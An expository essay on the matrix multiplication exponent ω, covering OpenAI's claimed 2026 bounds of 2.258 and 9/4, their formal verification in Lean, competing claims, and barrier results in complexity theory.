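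Zadeh's paper, dated 6 October 2026, lowers the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371177 to 2.37115924. For matrices with a billion rows, that difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.0004 in the number of operations. Zadeh checked the result with exact fractions and published a verifier that anyone can run. By the date of the paper, OpenAI already had a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25.

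### Three upper bounds from OpenAI

Before its November preprint on the lower bound, OpenAI wrote three preprints with new upper bounds on ω. Li lists their identifiers, which date two to 24 September and the third, with the 9/4 bound, to 2 October. The third may have become public slightly later, because HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* quotes a statement that places the bound in "the October 6 release". NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* dates it to 2 October but mistakenly gives the bound as 2.371177, the August record.

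The first preprint was a technically involved refinement of the laser method and improved the record only slightly. The second reached 2.258 by removing the obstacle that Coppersmith and Winograd had identified. Li restates its key step as the "untwisting lemma". Suppose many matrix products of the same shape are added into one output table, but each scrambles the table's rows and columns differently. The lemma shows that they can still be merged into one larger matrix product, as if the scramblings matched. This works only asymptotically, with many copies of the whole arrangement, but that is enough to bound ω.

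The proof uses a polynomial multiplication, which takes little computation, as a helper, or catalyst. Combining it with the tangled products makes it possible to separate them by a variant of Strassen's scaling trick. If a bundle contains q tangled products, 2q copies of the bundle yield q copies of the single large product. Li shows that the q cancels, so two copies of the bundle yield one large product. That still wastes a factor of 2. But applying the argument to a combination of r bundles at once also wastes only a factor of 2 in total, so the waste per bundle is a factor of the r-th root of 2. For r = 100 that is about 0.7 percent, and it approaches zero as r grows.

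Applying the lemma to the task that Strassen used in 1986 lowers the bound from 2.479 to 2.322, the figure that the faulty argument had produced. This result alone would have beaten every record up to August 2026, without the Coppersmith–Winograd task or any large optimization.

### How cheap polynomial products give 9/4

The third preprint applies the same idea to the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with p and q coefficients term by term takes pq multiplications, but p + q − 1 are enough. The method is to evaluate both polynomials at p + q − 1 fixed points, multiply the two values at each point, and find the only polynomial with p + q − 1 coefficients that fits the results. For 2 + 3t and 5 + 7t, the products of the values at 0, 1 and −1 are 10, 60 and 2, which give 10 + 29t + 21t². Karatsuba's trick is the same idea with slightly different points. Two polynomials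 with 1,000 coefficients each take 1,999 multiplications instead of a million. Multiplications by fixed constants, which the evaluation requires, aren't counted here, for the same reason that additions aren't.

To turn this saving into one for matrices, one has to extract matrix products from polynomial products. Let v(p, q) be the volume of matrix multiplication that one can get, per copy, from many copies of a product of polynomials with p and q coefficients. Swapping p and q makes no difference. Li derives three further facts:

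- v(p, 1) = p, because multiplying p coefficients by a single number is already a small matrix product.
- v(p, q) is at least the average of v(p, q − 1) and v(p, q + 1). Two products that share the polynomial with p coefficients can be traded for two others, in which the second polynomial is one coefficient shorter and one coefficient longer.
- v(p, 3q + p − 1) is at least 3 × v(p, q). One long product contains three shorter ones.

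In the last of these, the lowest q and highest q coefficients of the long polynomial give two products that don't overlap. The coefficients between them allow a third product, with an input and the output exchanged. Although these pieces share an input, the untwisting lemma allows their volumes to be added.

Lengthening the second polynomial from q to 3q + p − 1 coefficients takes 2q + p − 1 steps and at least triples v, so v rises by at least twice its starting value. By the averaging rule, each step raises v by no more than the one before, so the first step raises it by at least the average amount. When p and q are equal, that is at least about 2/(3p) of v's starting value. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient therefore raises v by at least about 4/(3p) of its value, and a quantity that grows at this rate grows like p^(4/3).

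So 2p − 1 multiplications yield a volume of at least p^(4/3). A matrix product of volume V needs at least V^(ω/3) multiplications, because a square product has volume n³ and needs about n^ω. Therefore p^(4ω/9) ≤ 2p − 1 for every p. If ω were above 9/4, the left side would exceed the right for large enough p, so ω is at most 9/4. Because of the factor of 2 on the right, the bound approaches 9/4 slowly as p grows. It is 2.48 for p = 1,000, 2.36 for a million and 2.31 for a trillion.

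### Independent versions of the proof

According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, the original proof takes 13 pages and comes with a Lean version over the complex numbers. The proof gives no explicit algorithm because it relies on Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, which compares tasks using a family of numerical measures. If every measure in the family permits converting one task into another, the conversion exists, at least asymptotically.

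Amanov and colleagues, whose version holds over every field, also show how to multiply an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix in about n² operations. The exponent of 2 is the lowest possible, because the answer has n² entries. The laser method achieved this exponent only for inner dimensions up to about n^0.32. For n = 1 million, that is about 85, compared with 1,000 for the new result. Li traces these rectangular bounds to a note by Przemysław Uznański that an AI model wrote.

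Doğan and colleagues replaced the spectral measures with a variant of the "value", a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced. Li also gives a proof of this kind. The spectral measures are therefore convenient but not essential, and a reader who doubts one proof of the 9/4 bound can check another.

In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Rafael Pass returned to the style of 1969 and built an identity for blocks. It multiplies a polynomial A by each of c + 1 polynomials, P₁ to P_(c+1). Pass first multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, ..., P_c − zP_(c+1), where z is the variable. He then shifts the results and adds them, which cancels everything except A × P₁ in the low powers of z and A × P_(c+1) in the high powers. He can read off A × P₁ and use it to recover the other products one after another. He also fits part of one more product into the gap between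 the low and high powers. This gives c + 2 useful results from c multiplications, though each encoded polynomial is one coefficient longer.

By repeating this in many variables, Pass obtains any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is below the August record. At c = 100 it gives 2.261, and the value approaches 2.25 as c grows. The algorithm is explicit, but Pass calls it "galactic", meaning it would be faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

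### Small matrices

AI systems had worked on matrix multiplication before, mostly by searching for methods that need fewer multiplications at small fixed sizes. Applying Strassen's identity twice takes 49 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search as a game, found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Kasanmascheff reports that in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

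But in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Winograd had already published a method that takes 48 multiplications for matrices of this size. It computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ as (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂. This uses three products instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused. For 4-by-4 matrices, the 16 entries take two products each, and the four rows and four columns also take two each, for 48 in all.

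Winograd's formula assumes that a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂, so it doesn't work on blocks and can't lower ω, whereas AlphaEvolve's scheme does work on blocks. A claim that nobody had managed 48 multiplications before 2025 is therefore true only of methods that don't assume the order of multiplication can be swapped.

Even a 4×4 scheme that works on blocks lowers the exponent only slightly. Repeating a 48-product scheme on ever smaller blocks gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.79. This is slightly lower than Strassen's 2.81 but far above the 2.52 that Schönhage had reached by 1981. The search for a low exponent had long been separate from the search for small schemes.

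### What the plateau was evidence of

In August 2026, after 36 years of work by capable people, the best known exponent was still about 2.37. Like the failures of the fifty searchers, this plateau was mostly evidence about a shared technique, in this case the laser method. Many specialists were right not to conclude from it that the true exponent was close to 2.37. They expected ω to be 2, and they had proofs that the laser method could not go much further on the Coppersmith–Winograd task.

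In 2003 Henry Cohn and Chris Umans proposed another approach, based on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. But Li notes that researchers using either this approach or the laser method first fix a way of writing the task as a table of coefficients, then look for entries to delete. The new argument avoids this pattern because the catalyst thoroughly mixes the coefficients. Since different approaches can share steps, the number of approaches, like the number of researchers, can overstate how widely a field has searched.

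But the shared technique doesn't explain everything. Coppersmith and Winograd had described the obstacle in print in 1990, and the tools that removed it were old. Li conjectured the untwisting lemma in the spring of 2026. He tested it on the examples he could compute and came to believe it, but he couldn't prove it despite several attempts, computer experiments and consultations with AI models. A few months later, OpenAI's preprints contained a proof, which Li presents in about two pages. Evidently, even a specialist who already has the right statement can have only a small chance of finding a short proof.

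Using AI was also not enough by itself to produce a large improvement. AlphaEvolve, used within the laser method, helped lower the exponent by 0.00016. OpenAI's first preprint refined the same method and also gained little. The drop of more than 0.11 came with the second preprint, which has the same date but uses a different technique.

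## Proofs that no faster method exists

After October 2026, mathematicians had several proofs, including one by Doğan and colleagues, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. They didn't know whether another method could achieve a lower exponent. Only a lower bound can rule that out, and for most tasks the best proved lower bound is far below the number of steps the best known method takes. Sorting is an exception, and its lower bound has a short proof.

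### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose a sorting method can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time to see which is larger. Five items can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and a correct method has to tell all of them apart, because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons have at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of outcomes. At least two of the 120 orders must therefore produce the same combination. The method then rearranges both in the same way and gets at least one of them wrong. So every such method, including any that nobody has thought of yet, needs at least seven comparisons for some inputs.

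Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. We compare two pairs, then compare the larger items of the two pairs, and name these four items so that a < b < d and c < d. We place the fifth item, e, among a, b and d by comparing it first with b and then with a or d. That makes five comparisons. Since c is smaller than d, we only need to place it among a, b and possibly e, which takes at most two more comparisons.

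In general, n items can be in n! orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so sorting the items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that repeatedly merges sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 18.95 million. So no method that uses only comparisons, including any not yet invented, can improve on merge sort's worst case at this size by more than about 2.4 percent.

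| Items | Possible orders | log₂(n!), rounded up | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 29 | 30 |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 33 | 34 |

For 12 items the formula gives 29 comparisons, which is one too few. There are 2^29, or about 537 million, combinations of 29 outcomes, slightly more than the number of possible orders, so a method with 29 comparisons would have to split the remaining orders almost evenly every time. In 1965 Mark Wells used a computer to search through the possible strategies and found none that does. Because the search covered every case, it proves that no such method exists.

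A clerk can sort a million files, each labelled with a six-digit number, by dealing them into ten piles by the last digit, stacking the piles in order, and repeating this for each digit from the fifth back to the first. With two-digit numbers, the list 52, 37, 31, 57 becomes 31, 52, 37, 57 after the first round and 31, 37, 52, 57 after the second. Files with the same digit in a round keep the order they already had, which preserves the sorting from earlier rounds. This method, called radix sort, takes six million placements and no comparisons.

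The lower bound counts comparisons, which have two possible outcomes. Radix sort reads digits instead, which have ten, so it doesn't refute the bound. By the same counting argument, sorting a million differently labelled files one digit at a time takes at least 5.57 million readings. But the clerk can use a thousand piles and read three digits at a time, and then two million placements are enough. Someone who took the comparison bound for a limit on all sorting would have overestimated the work about ninefold, although the proof is correct.

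### What was known about matrices

Before November 2026, mathematicians knew the exact minimum number of products needed to multiply two matrices only for very small sizes. Hopcroft and Kerr, and separately Winograd, proved in 1971 that 2-by-2 matrices need at least the seven products Strassen's method uses. Nobody has found the exact minimum for 3-by-3 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, which lies between 19 products and the 23 used by Laderman's 1976 method.

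The gap may have closed in arithmetic modulo 2. C. Wang raised the lower bound there to 20 in 2026 with an automated proof that splits the problem into 496 classes, and Beuchert checked the proof independently. Others raised the bound further, and *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) claims to prove that 22 products are not enough.

Such results don't limit ω, because a better identity may exist for larger blocks. A limit on ω has to hold for every size. For general n, J. M. Landsberg improved on Bläser's lower bound for methods of Strassen's type, but only to about 3n² multiplications.

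In 2002 Ran Raz proved a lower bound on the order of n² log n operations for a restricted model, which exceeds any constant multiple of n² when n is large enough. The bound applies to circuits, or fixed lists of arithmetic operations, that work with real or complex numbers and never multiply by a constant larger than 1 in absolute value. Strassen's method fits this description, since its only constants are 1 and −1. The logarithm adds little, since in base 2 it is only about 30 for matrices with a billion rows. Raz's bound was compatible with ω = 2, because any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01, eventually overtakes log n.

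### The conjecture that ω = 2

Many specialists believed that ω was 2. Sun (2026), in *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, calls this a long-standing standard conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who expressed extreme confidence in it. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a larger value either.

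One argument that ω = 2 is that nobody had proved a lower bound above 2 in more than fifty years. This reverses Kolmogorov's reasoning, and the formula for failed searches still applies. The detection probability d is now the chance that researchers would have proved ω > 2 if it were true.

Even if ω is greater than 2, researchers probably had only a tiny chance, d, of proving it in the past half century. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that nearly all yes-or-no questions about n bits need circuits with roughly 2^n/n logic gates, because there are far more such questions than small circuits. Yet for questions whose answers are easy to check, which include most of those people care about, nobody has proved a bound for general circuits above a small multiple of n. Researchers strongly suspect that many of these questions are much harder than that. If they are right, strong lower bounds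 exist that their techniques have failed to prove. With d = 0.02 (an invented figure), half a century of failure would raise the probability that ω = 2 from 0.5 to only 0.505.

In August 2026, it was no more reasonable to conclude that ω was 2 because no proof excluded it than to conclude that it was 2.37 because no known method went lower. If OpenAI's November preprint is right, ω is 2.25, so both conclusions were wrong.

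### OpenAI's claim that 9/4 is the limit

The preprint of 24 November, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, contains a claimed proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. According to Kasanmascheff, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model behind it had been working on the lower bound since the October release, about seven weeks earlier.

A lower bound on the exponent also gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed for each matrix size. A method that multiplies m-by-m blocks with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log m, so if no exponent below 9/4 is possible, r must be at least m^(9/4), or 2,436 for 32-by-32 matrices. According to Kasanmascheff, the preprint uses this link to derive its bound of n^(9/4)/2 for circuits that may also divide. For 2-by-2 matrices, that bound requires only three multiplications, while the true minimum is seven.

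The proof uses the problem of checking whether a list contains the same word twice, which seems unrelated to matrices. Sorting the list puts equal words next to each other, so only neighbours need to be compared. In OpenAI's preprint, such tests are networks of junctions joined by wires, and each junction handles at most three bits. A network's size is its number of junctions and wires. A separate theorem shows that the size per bit of input must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work among them.

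Suppose that some method multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4. According to Maier and Kasanmascheff, it would supply identities for compressing many of these networks into one, by letting separate lists share table lookups and by joining wires at fewer junctions. Repeating the compression would eventually reduce the resources needed to below the lower bound, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

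The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture. The preprint assigns each multiplication task a "price", which behaves like a distance between the places where its shared indices lie. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle. In the critical case, three equal arms join the triangle's corners to a point in the middle, which gives the ratio 9/4. Maier writes that most of the 111 pages derive the compression from this picture, and he leaves it to specialists in algebraic complexity to judge that part.

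### What the computer checks cover

A reader can trust a Lean proof without following it if the checking software works and the formal statement means what it should. The statement here is that the best exponent for programs that add, subtract and multiply is 9/4 over every field, which is short enough for Maier to have read.

The result depends on 257,771 lines of Lean code. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's self-published *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported rebuilding them. Two separately written checkers accepted the code, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Kasanmascheff describes another audit, organized by Carlos Toledo with the help of AI, in which three checkers accepted the result for methods without division.

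Go Check Yourself also found that the Lean files prove the lower bound for repeat-checking networks without relying on the companion papers that the preprint cites for it.

Kasanmascheff writes that OpenAI's formal result covers methods that use division, but Maier found no division in the statement he read. The difference matters little for the exponent, but OpenAI lists the bound of n^(9/4)/2 at each size as unformalized. Unformalized results deserve more caution. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

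Aaronson reacted on 25 November, before the early December reruns. He had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. He still presumes that proofs released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic are correct until he hears otherwise, citing the companies' record of backing up their claims in Lean. He doesn't say that he checked this proof. Kasanmascheff reports that in an update the next day, Aaronson argued that software can verify a proof before mathematicians understand its ideas. The November result seems to be in that position now, with good evidence that the formal theorem is true but no published explanation of why from an outside specialist.

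### The circuit bound inside the proof

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT singled out the intermediate step, a lower bound on networks that check for repeats. It implies that ordinary Boolean circuits, built from two-input logic gates, need at least about n(log n)^a gates to check a list of n bits for repeats, for some positive constant a. Fakti.bg reports that earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Williams compared the problem to a black hole for research since the early 1970s. According to Infobae, Zamir thinks the circuit bound may matter more than the matrix result, and he said that if the chance of someone resolving P versus NP had been 1 percent the day before, it might now be 5 percent.

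OpenAI's Lean files cover the special networks but not the step from logic gates to networks, which the preprint explains only in words. Go Check Yourself formalizes that step in Lean. It turns a circuit with s gates and n input bits into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 junctions, so a small circuit would give a small network of the kind the proof rules out. The audit also includes an explicit correct circuit, which shows that the definitions allow at least one. If they accidentally allowed none, the claim that every correct circuit is large would be true but would tell us nothing.

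The proof shows only that the constant a is positive, so its value is unknown. In the audit's version, for lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each, a circuit needs more than n(w^a − 3)/4 gates once w is large enough. If a were 0.1, that expression would be positive only when w exceeds 3^10, or 59,049, which means lists of more than 2^59,049 words. Theorists value the bound because nobody had proved one of this kind before, but it has no bearing on the size of any circuit that people will build.

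On 4 December, a separate preprint appeared with a superlinear bound for the same problem. Fakti.bg described it as not yet peer-reviewed, and OpenAI's proof hasn't been peer-reviewed either.

### Sun's claim that ω = 2

Zhi-Wei Sun's preprint contradicts OpenAI's lower bound, which appeared later. Sun claims that one can multiply 2^n-by-2^n matrices with 2^(2n+1) products, twice the number of entries in the answer, for every n from 5 upwards. The products are approximate in the sense that Bini and his colleagues introduced in 1979, which is enough for bounding ω. Dividing the logarithm of the number of products by that of the matrix size would give an exponent of at most 2 + 1/n. This bound is 2.2 for 32-by-32 matrices and 2.1 for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, and it approaches 2 as the matrices grow.

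OpenAI's bound applies to Sun's method because the method only adds and multiplies. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claims the n^(9/4) bound for approximate products. For 32-by-32 matrices, that bound requires at least 2,436 multiplications, but Sun's method uses 2,048, so at least one of the two claims is wrong.

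Sun's claim should be easier to test, since it rests on explicit constructions. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, he gives an exact version that uses 278,921,216 multiplications, about 1 percent fewer than Strassen's 282,475,249. A computer could expand the 32-by-32 construction and check whether it gives the right product. Sun describes his own verification package, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published an independent confirmation or refutation. For now the evidence favours OpenAI, because outside checkers have accepted a formal proof that is incompatible with Sun's theorem.

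### The Fourier transform

Along with the matrix preprint, OpenAI released a claim about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, the standard method since the 1960s, takes about N log N steps. Aaronson gives the new gate count as N × (log N)^(1/2 + o(1)), where the power on the logarithm can get arbitrarily close to one half. The claimed lower bound is a constant times N√(log N). For a million samples, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI formalized both bounds in Lean.

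Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that computing the Fourier transform of N values takes at least (N/2) log₂ N gates in a restricted kind of circuit, where each gate multiplies two values by fixed weights of size at most 1 and adds the results. The determinant of the transform, a single number computed from its table of coefficients, has size N^(N/2). Each gate can at most double the largest determinant one can form from the values computed so far. That determinant starts at 1, so reaching N^(N/2) takes at least (N/2) log₂ N gates.

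OpenAI's circuits may use weights of any size, so they fall outside Morgenstern's model, much as radix sort falls outside the comparison model. If the circuits work, then by his argument their weights must grow without limit as N grows, which could reduce accuracy on real machines.

Schönhage and Strassen's 1971 conjecture that integer multiplication needs at least n log n steps may also be false. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, lists work titled "Integer multiplication below n log n", which would disprove the conjecture if it is correct and concerns the same model of computation. The catalogue also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

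### Must there be a best method?

Some problems have no fastest method. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for any computable speedup, such as reducing the running time to its logarithm, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another program that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

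To build a problem with no fastest program, one numbers all programs and picks a function h that grows extremely fast. For each input x in turn, one finds the lowest-numbered program i, not yet refuted, that answers within h(x − i) steps, and refutes it by making the opposite answer correct. Any program i that is right on every input must therefore take more than h(x − i) steps on nearly all of them. But someone who knew which of the first thousand programs get refuted, and on which inputs, could store that finite list and simulate only the later programs, for at most h(x − 1,001) steps each. A longer list gives a faster program, and any list can be extended, so a faster program always exists. But no general procedure can compile these lists, so there may be no way to find that program.

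Blum's problems are artificial, but matrix multiplication has a mild form of the same property. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1982 that no single identity of Strassen's kind reaches the exponent ω, so a better identity always exists. The exponent ω is still well defined because it is the limit that these improvements approach.

We can also have a best method without knowing how fast it is. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search for tasks whose answers are easy to check. The search runs all programs side by side, giving half of the time to program 1, a quarter to program 2, an eighth to program 3, and so on. It checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. If program 20 is the fastest that works, the search takes about 2^20, or a million, times as long as running program 20 alone, plus the time for checking. This factor stays the same however large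 the input is, so no program can beat the search by more than a constant factor, though the constant is astronomically large for programs of realistic length.

Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 that a randomized test can check a matrix product in about n² steps. To test whether C is the product of A and B, one chooses a random column x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong C fails at least half the time, so twenty tests leave a chance of error below one in a million. Combined with Levin's search, this test gives a multiplication method whose exponent is ω, whatever ω is, with a small chance of error. Anyone could have written this method down in 1977, but they could not have learned from reading it whether ω was 2, 2.25 or 2.37, and the constant factor would have kept them from finding out by running it.

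## Proofs that one technique cannot go further

Proving a limit on one kind of method is often much easier than proving a limit on every method. Karatsuba's trick splits each of two numbers into halves and computes the product of the leading halves, the product of the trailing halves, and the sum of the two mixed products. None of these three is a combination of the other two, so no trick of this kind can use fewer than three multiplications or beat n^1.585. Andrei Toom got past this limit in 1963 by splitting the numbers into three parts, which took five multiplications where the school method needs nine, and reached n^1.465.

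The result about halves is a barrier, which is a theorem that no method in a particular family can pass a certain point. A lower bound is a theorem that no method at all can pass it. Both are equally certain, but a reader of a barrier has to check exactly which methods belong to the family.

A barrier changes the probabilities as much as if an unlimited number of searchers tried the same technique and failed. In the example of the fifty searchers, a barrier for their technique would immediately raise the probability that no faster method exists from 0.5 to 0.59, and researchers could then stop trying that technique.

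### Limits of the laser method

Li splits every earlier method of bounding ω into two steps. The first is to pick a starting task that needs few multiplications, such as the Coppersmith–Winograd task. The second is to work out how much matrix multiplication one can extract from many copies of that task. A barrier can restrict the starting task, the extraction method, or both.

In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved two limits on the bounds that the laser method can get from the Coppersmith–Winograd task. The version of the method used at the time, applied to ever higher powers of the task, can never give a bound below 2.3725. A much broader version can't give one below 2.3078. The record was then 2.37286, so the first limit left room for an improvement of less than 0.0004. Specialists concluded that analysing the 64th or 128th power would not improve the bound significantly.

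In 2023 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou passed the first barrier with a bound of 2.371866. They still used powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd task, but they analysed its pieces in a new, asymmetric way that the 2015 theorem did not cover. The entry *Matrix Multiplication* in an online catalogue of open problems, marked as checked on 10 August 2026, still lists 2.3725 as a limit on "laser-method analyses" of these powers. The same entry lists a record of 2.371339, which came from such an analysis. The theorem holds only for the laser method as people practised it in 2015.

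In 2018, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams studied a wider family of arguments with their "galactic method." It includes any argument that writes a task as a table of coefficients, scales the entries by powers of a small number λ, and keeps those that don't vanish. The laser method and Cohn and Umans's group-theoretic approach both fit this description. For a large class of tasks resembling Coppersmith and Winograd's, Alman and Williams proved that no such argument can bring the bound on ω below a certain constant greater than 2. The blog post *limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) compared this to looking for a function's best value by searching only the part of a huge space that one understands. This makes the search manageable, but the best value may lie elsewhere. On this reading, the barrier results from a convenient restriction on the search, and ω could still be 2.

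### What one can get back from a task

Alman, and separately Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam, then allowed any extraction. Their barriers compare the number of multiplications a starting task needs with the number of independent multiplications it can yield. Suppose many copies of the task take C multiplications in total and can be converted into the product of two N-by-N matrices. Strassen's scaling trick can turn this product into about N² independent multiplications. So if the copies can yield at most C^(1 − δ) independent multiplications, then N² is at most about C^(1 − δ), and C is at least about N^(2/(1 − δ)). The task therefore cannot give an upper bound on ω below 2/(1 − δ).

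For the Coppersmith–Winograd tasks, Li gives the limit as 2.16805, which makes 1 − δ about 0.92. At that value, copies that take a million multiplications yield at most about 343,000.

### How the 2026 proofs got past the barriers

OpenAI's second preprint reached 2.258, below both of the 2015 figures, with a main starting task from the Coppersmith–Winograd family. The new element was therefore the extraction. The barriers of 2015 and 2018 cover arguments that delete or scale the entries of the task itself. OpenAI's proof first adds a catalyst, the helper polynomial multiplication, and later cancels it. Deleting and scaling are still central to the proof, but the efficient method for computing the catalyst is a different kind of step, so the barriers do not cover the proof as a whole.

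The 2.16805 barrier holds for any extraction, including one with a catalyst, so it still applies to the Coppersmith–Winograd tasks. OpenAI's third preprint, which reached 2.25, started from the product of two polynomials instead. Multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each takes 2p − 1 multiplications. Strassen's scaling can keep only the products of coefficients in matching positions, which all end up in different places in the answer, so one recovers at least p independent multiplications. Losing a factor of 2 hardly affects the exponent when p is large. The barrier for this product is therefore at most 2.20 for p = 1,000 and 2.10 for p = 1 million, and it approaches 2 as p grows.

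Polynomial products were already known. Li suggests that researchers kept to the Coppersmith–Winograd tasks partly because the laser method offered no good way to exploit the middle part of a polynomial product, which contains most of its terms.

### The barrier at 9/4

On 22 October, Amanov and colleagues published what they call an operational barrier for the new technique. They showed that combining the ingredients of OpenAI's proof by the usual rules cannot give a bound on ω below 9/4. Those rules allow doing tasks side by side, nesting one task inside another, exchanging inputs and outputs, and repeating these steps any number of times.

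The proof gives a score to every task built from polynomial products, and no ingredient can turn a task into one with a higher score. A set of r independent multiplications scores r, and the product of two n-by-n matrices scores n^(9/4). So an ingredient can turn r multiplications into such a product only if r is at least n^(9/4).

For polynomials with x and y coefficients, where x is the smaller number, the score is

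((3x − 1)/2)^(1/4) × ((x + 2y − 1)/2)^(3/4).

A 2-by-2 product, which multiplies two polynomials with two coefficients each, scores 2.5. Computing it takes three multiplications, which together score 3, so the score falls. When several products share a polynomial, the total is the sum of their scores, each raised to the power 4/3. One ingredient replaces two 2-by-2 products with a 2-by-1 and a 2-by-3 product, and the total falls from 6.79 to 6.75. Another splits a 2-by-4 product into three 2-by-1 products, and the total falls from 6.11 to 6. Amanov and colleagues prove that these ingredients never raise the total, whatever the sizes. A new ingredient could help to get below 9/4 only if it raised some score, so researchers can quickly test a new idea by checking whether it does.

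The rule scores only expressions built from polynomial products, and the proof checks it only against a listed set of conversions. The authors did not know whether the rule could be extended to all tasks without any valid conversion raising a task's score. If it could, they noted, ω would be exactly 9/4.

### Could anyone have told the difference?

If OpenAI's November preprint is right, 9/4 is a limit of the problem itself, and the barrier proved a month earlier was already at that value. The older barriers applied only to particular tasks and techniques.

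| Barrier | Starting task | Permitted extraction | No bound on ω below | Passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall | Coppersmith–Winograd | Laser method of 2015 | 2.3725 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall | Coppersmith–Winograd | Broad generalization of it | 2.3078 | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Alman; Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam | Coppersmith–Winograd | Any | 2.16805 | No |
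| Amanov and colleagues | Polynomial products | October ingredients | 2.25 | No |

In early November nobody could reliably tell whether 9/4 was a limit of the technique or of the problem itself. The barrier matched the best known bound exactly, but that only meant that the same ingredients could not produce a better bound. The record had also come within 0.0004 of 2.3725, which turned out to be a limit of the technique.

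Other proofs also stopped at 9/4, but this is only weak evidence of a limit. Doğan and colleagues used OpenAI's conversions between polynomial products, so their proof could hardly have gone further. Pass's explicit identities approached 9/4 in a different way, which is slightly stronger evidence, but they were also built from polynomial products.

A stronger hint of a limit was that, as Amanov and colleagues remark, one could add many more conversions to their list without breaking the scoring rule. A limit of the problem has to hold under every valid conversion, so each conversion that leaves the rule intact is some evidence for one. But people could test only the conversions they knew, and in August nobody knew how to use a catalyst in this way.

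There was also evidence against a limit of 9/4. Researchers had already passed two barriers, many specialists expected ω to be 2, and Li knew of no barrier above 2 for polynomial products with unrestricted extraction. A reader could reasonably have raised their probability for 9/4 after 22 October, but not to a high level. Whether 9/4 is the limit depends on whether some score for all tasks gives n^(9/4) to matrix multiplication, and showing that one does amounts to proving the lower bound.

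### Barriers to proving lower bounds

Techniques for proving lower bounds have barriers too. The best-known barriers concern the P versus NP question. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers one fixed kind of question. They constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P and NP differ.

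The second oracle can work like a password checker. A program given the right 100-bit password can confirm it with one query, but finding out whether any password works may require trying all 2^100 passwords.

Many classical proofs, including Blum's, involve running programs and then contradicting their answers, without looking at how the programs work. Such proofs relativize, meaning they remain valid if every program gets the same oracle. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also apply with the first oracle, where P = NP, so no such proof can exist. The second oracle rules out a relativizing proof that P = NP.

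Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described another obstacle, natural proofs, in 1994. To show that a function needs large circuits, researchers often look for a property that the function has but no function with small circuits has. Such a proof is natural if a substantial share of all functions have the property and a computer can test for it reasonably fast, given a function's full table of values. Most known bounds for restricted kinds of circuits had come from natural proofs.

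Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that are extremely hard to tell apart from random ones. A natural proof would supply a test that tells them apart, because random functions often have the property the proof relies on and functions with small circuits never do. So if they are right, no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits larger than every polynomial in the input length. Unlike the barriers for matrix multiplication, this one depends on an unproved assumption.

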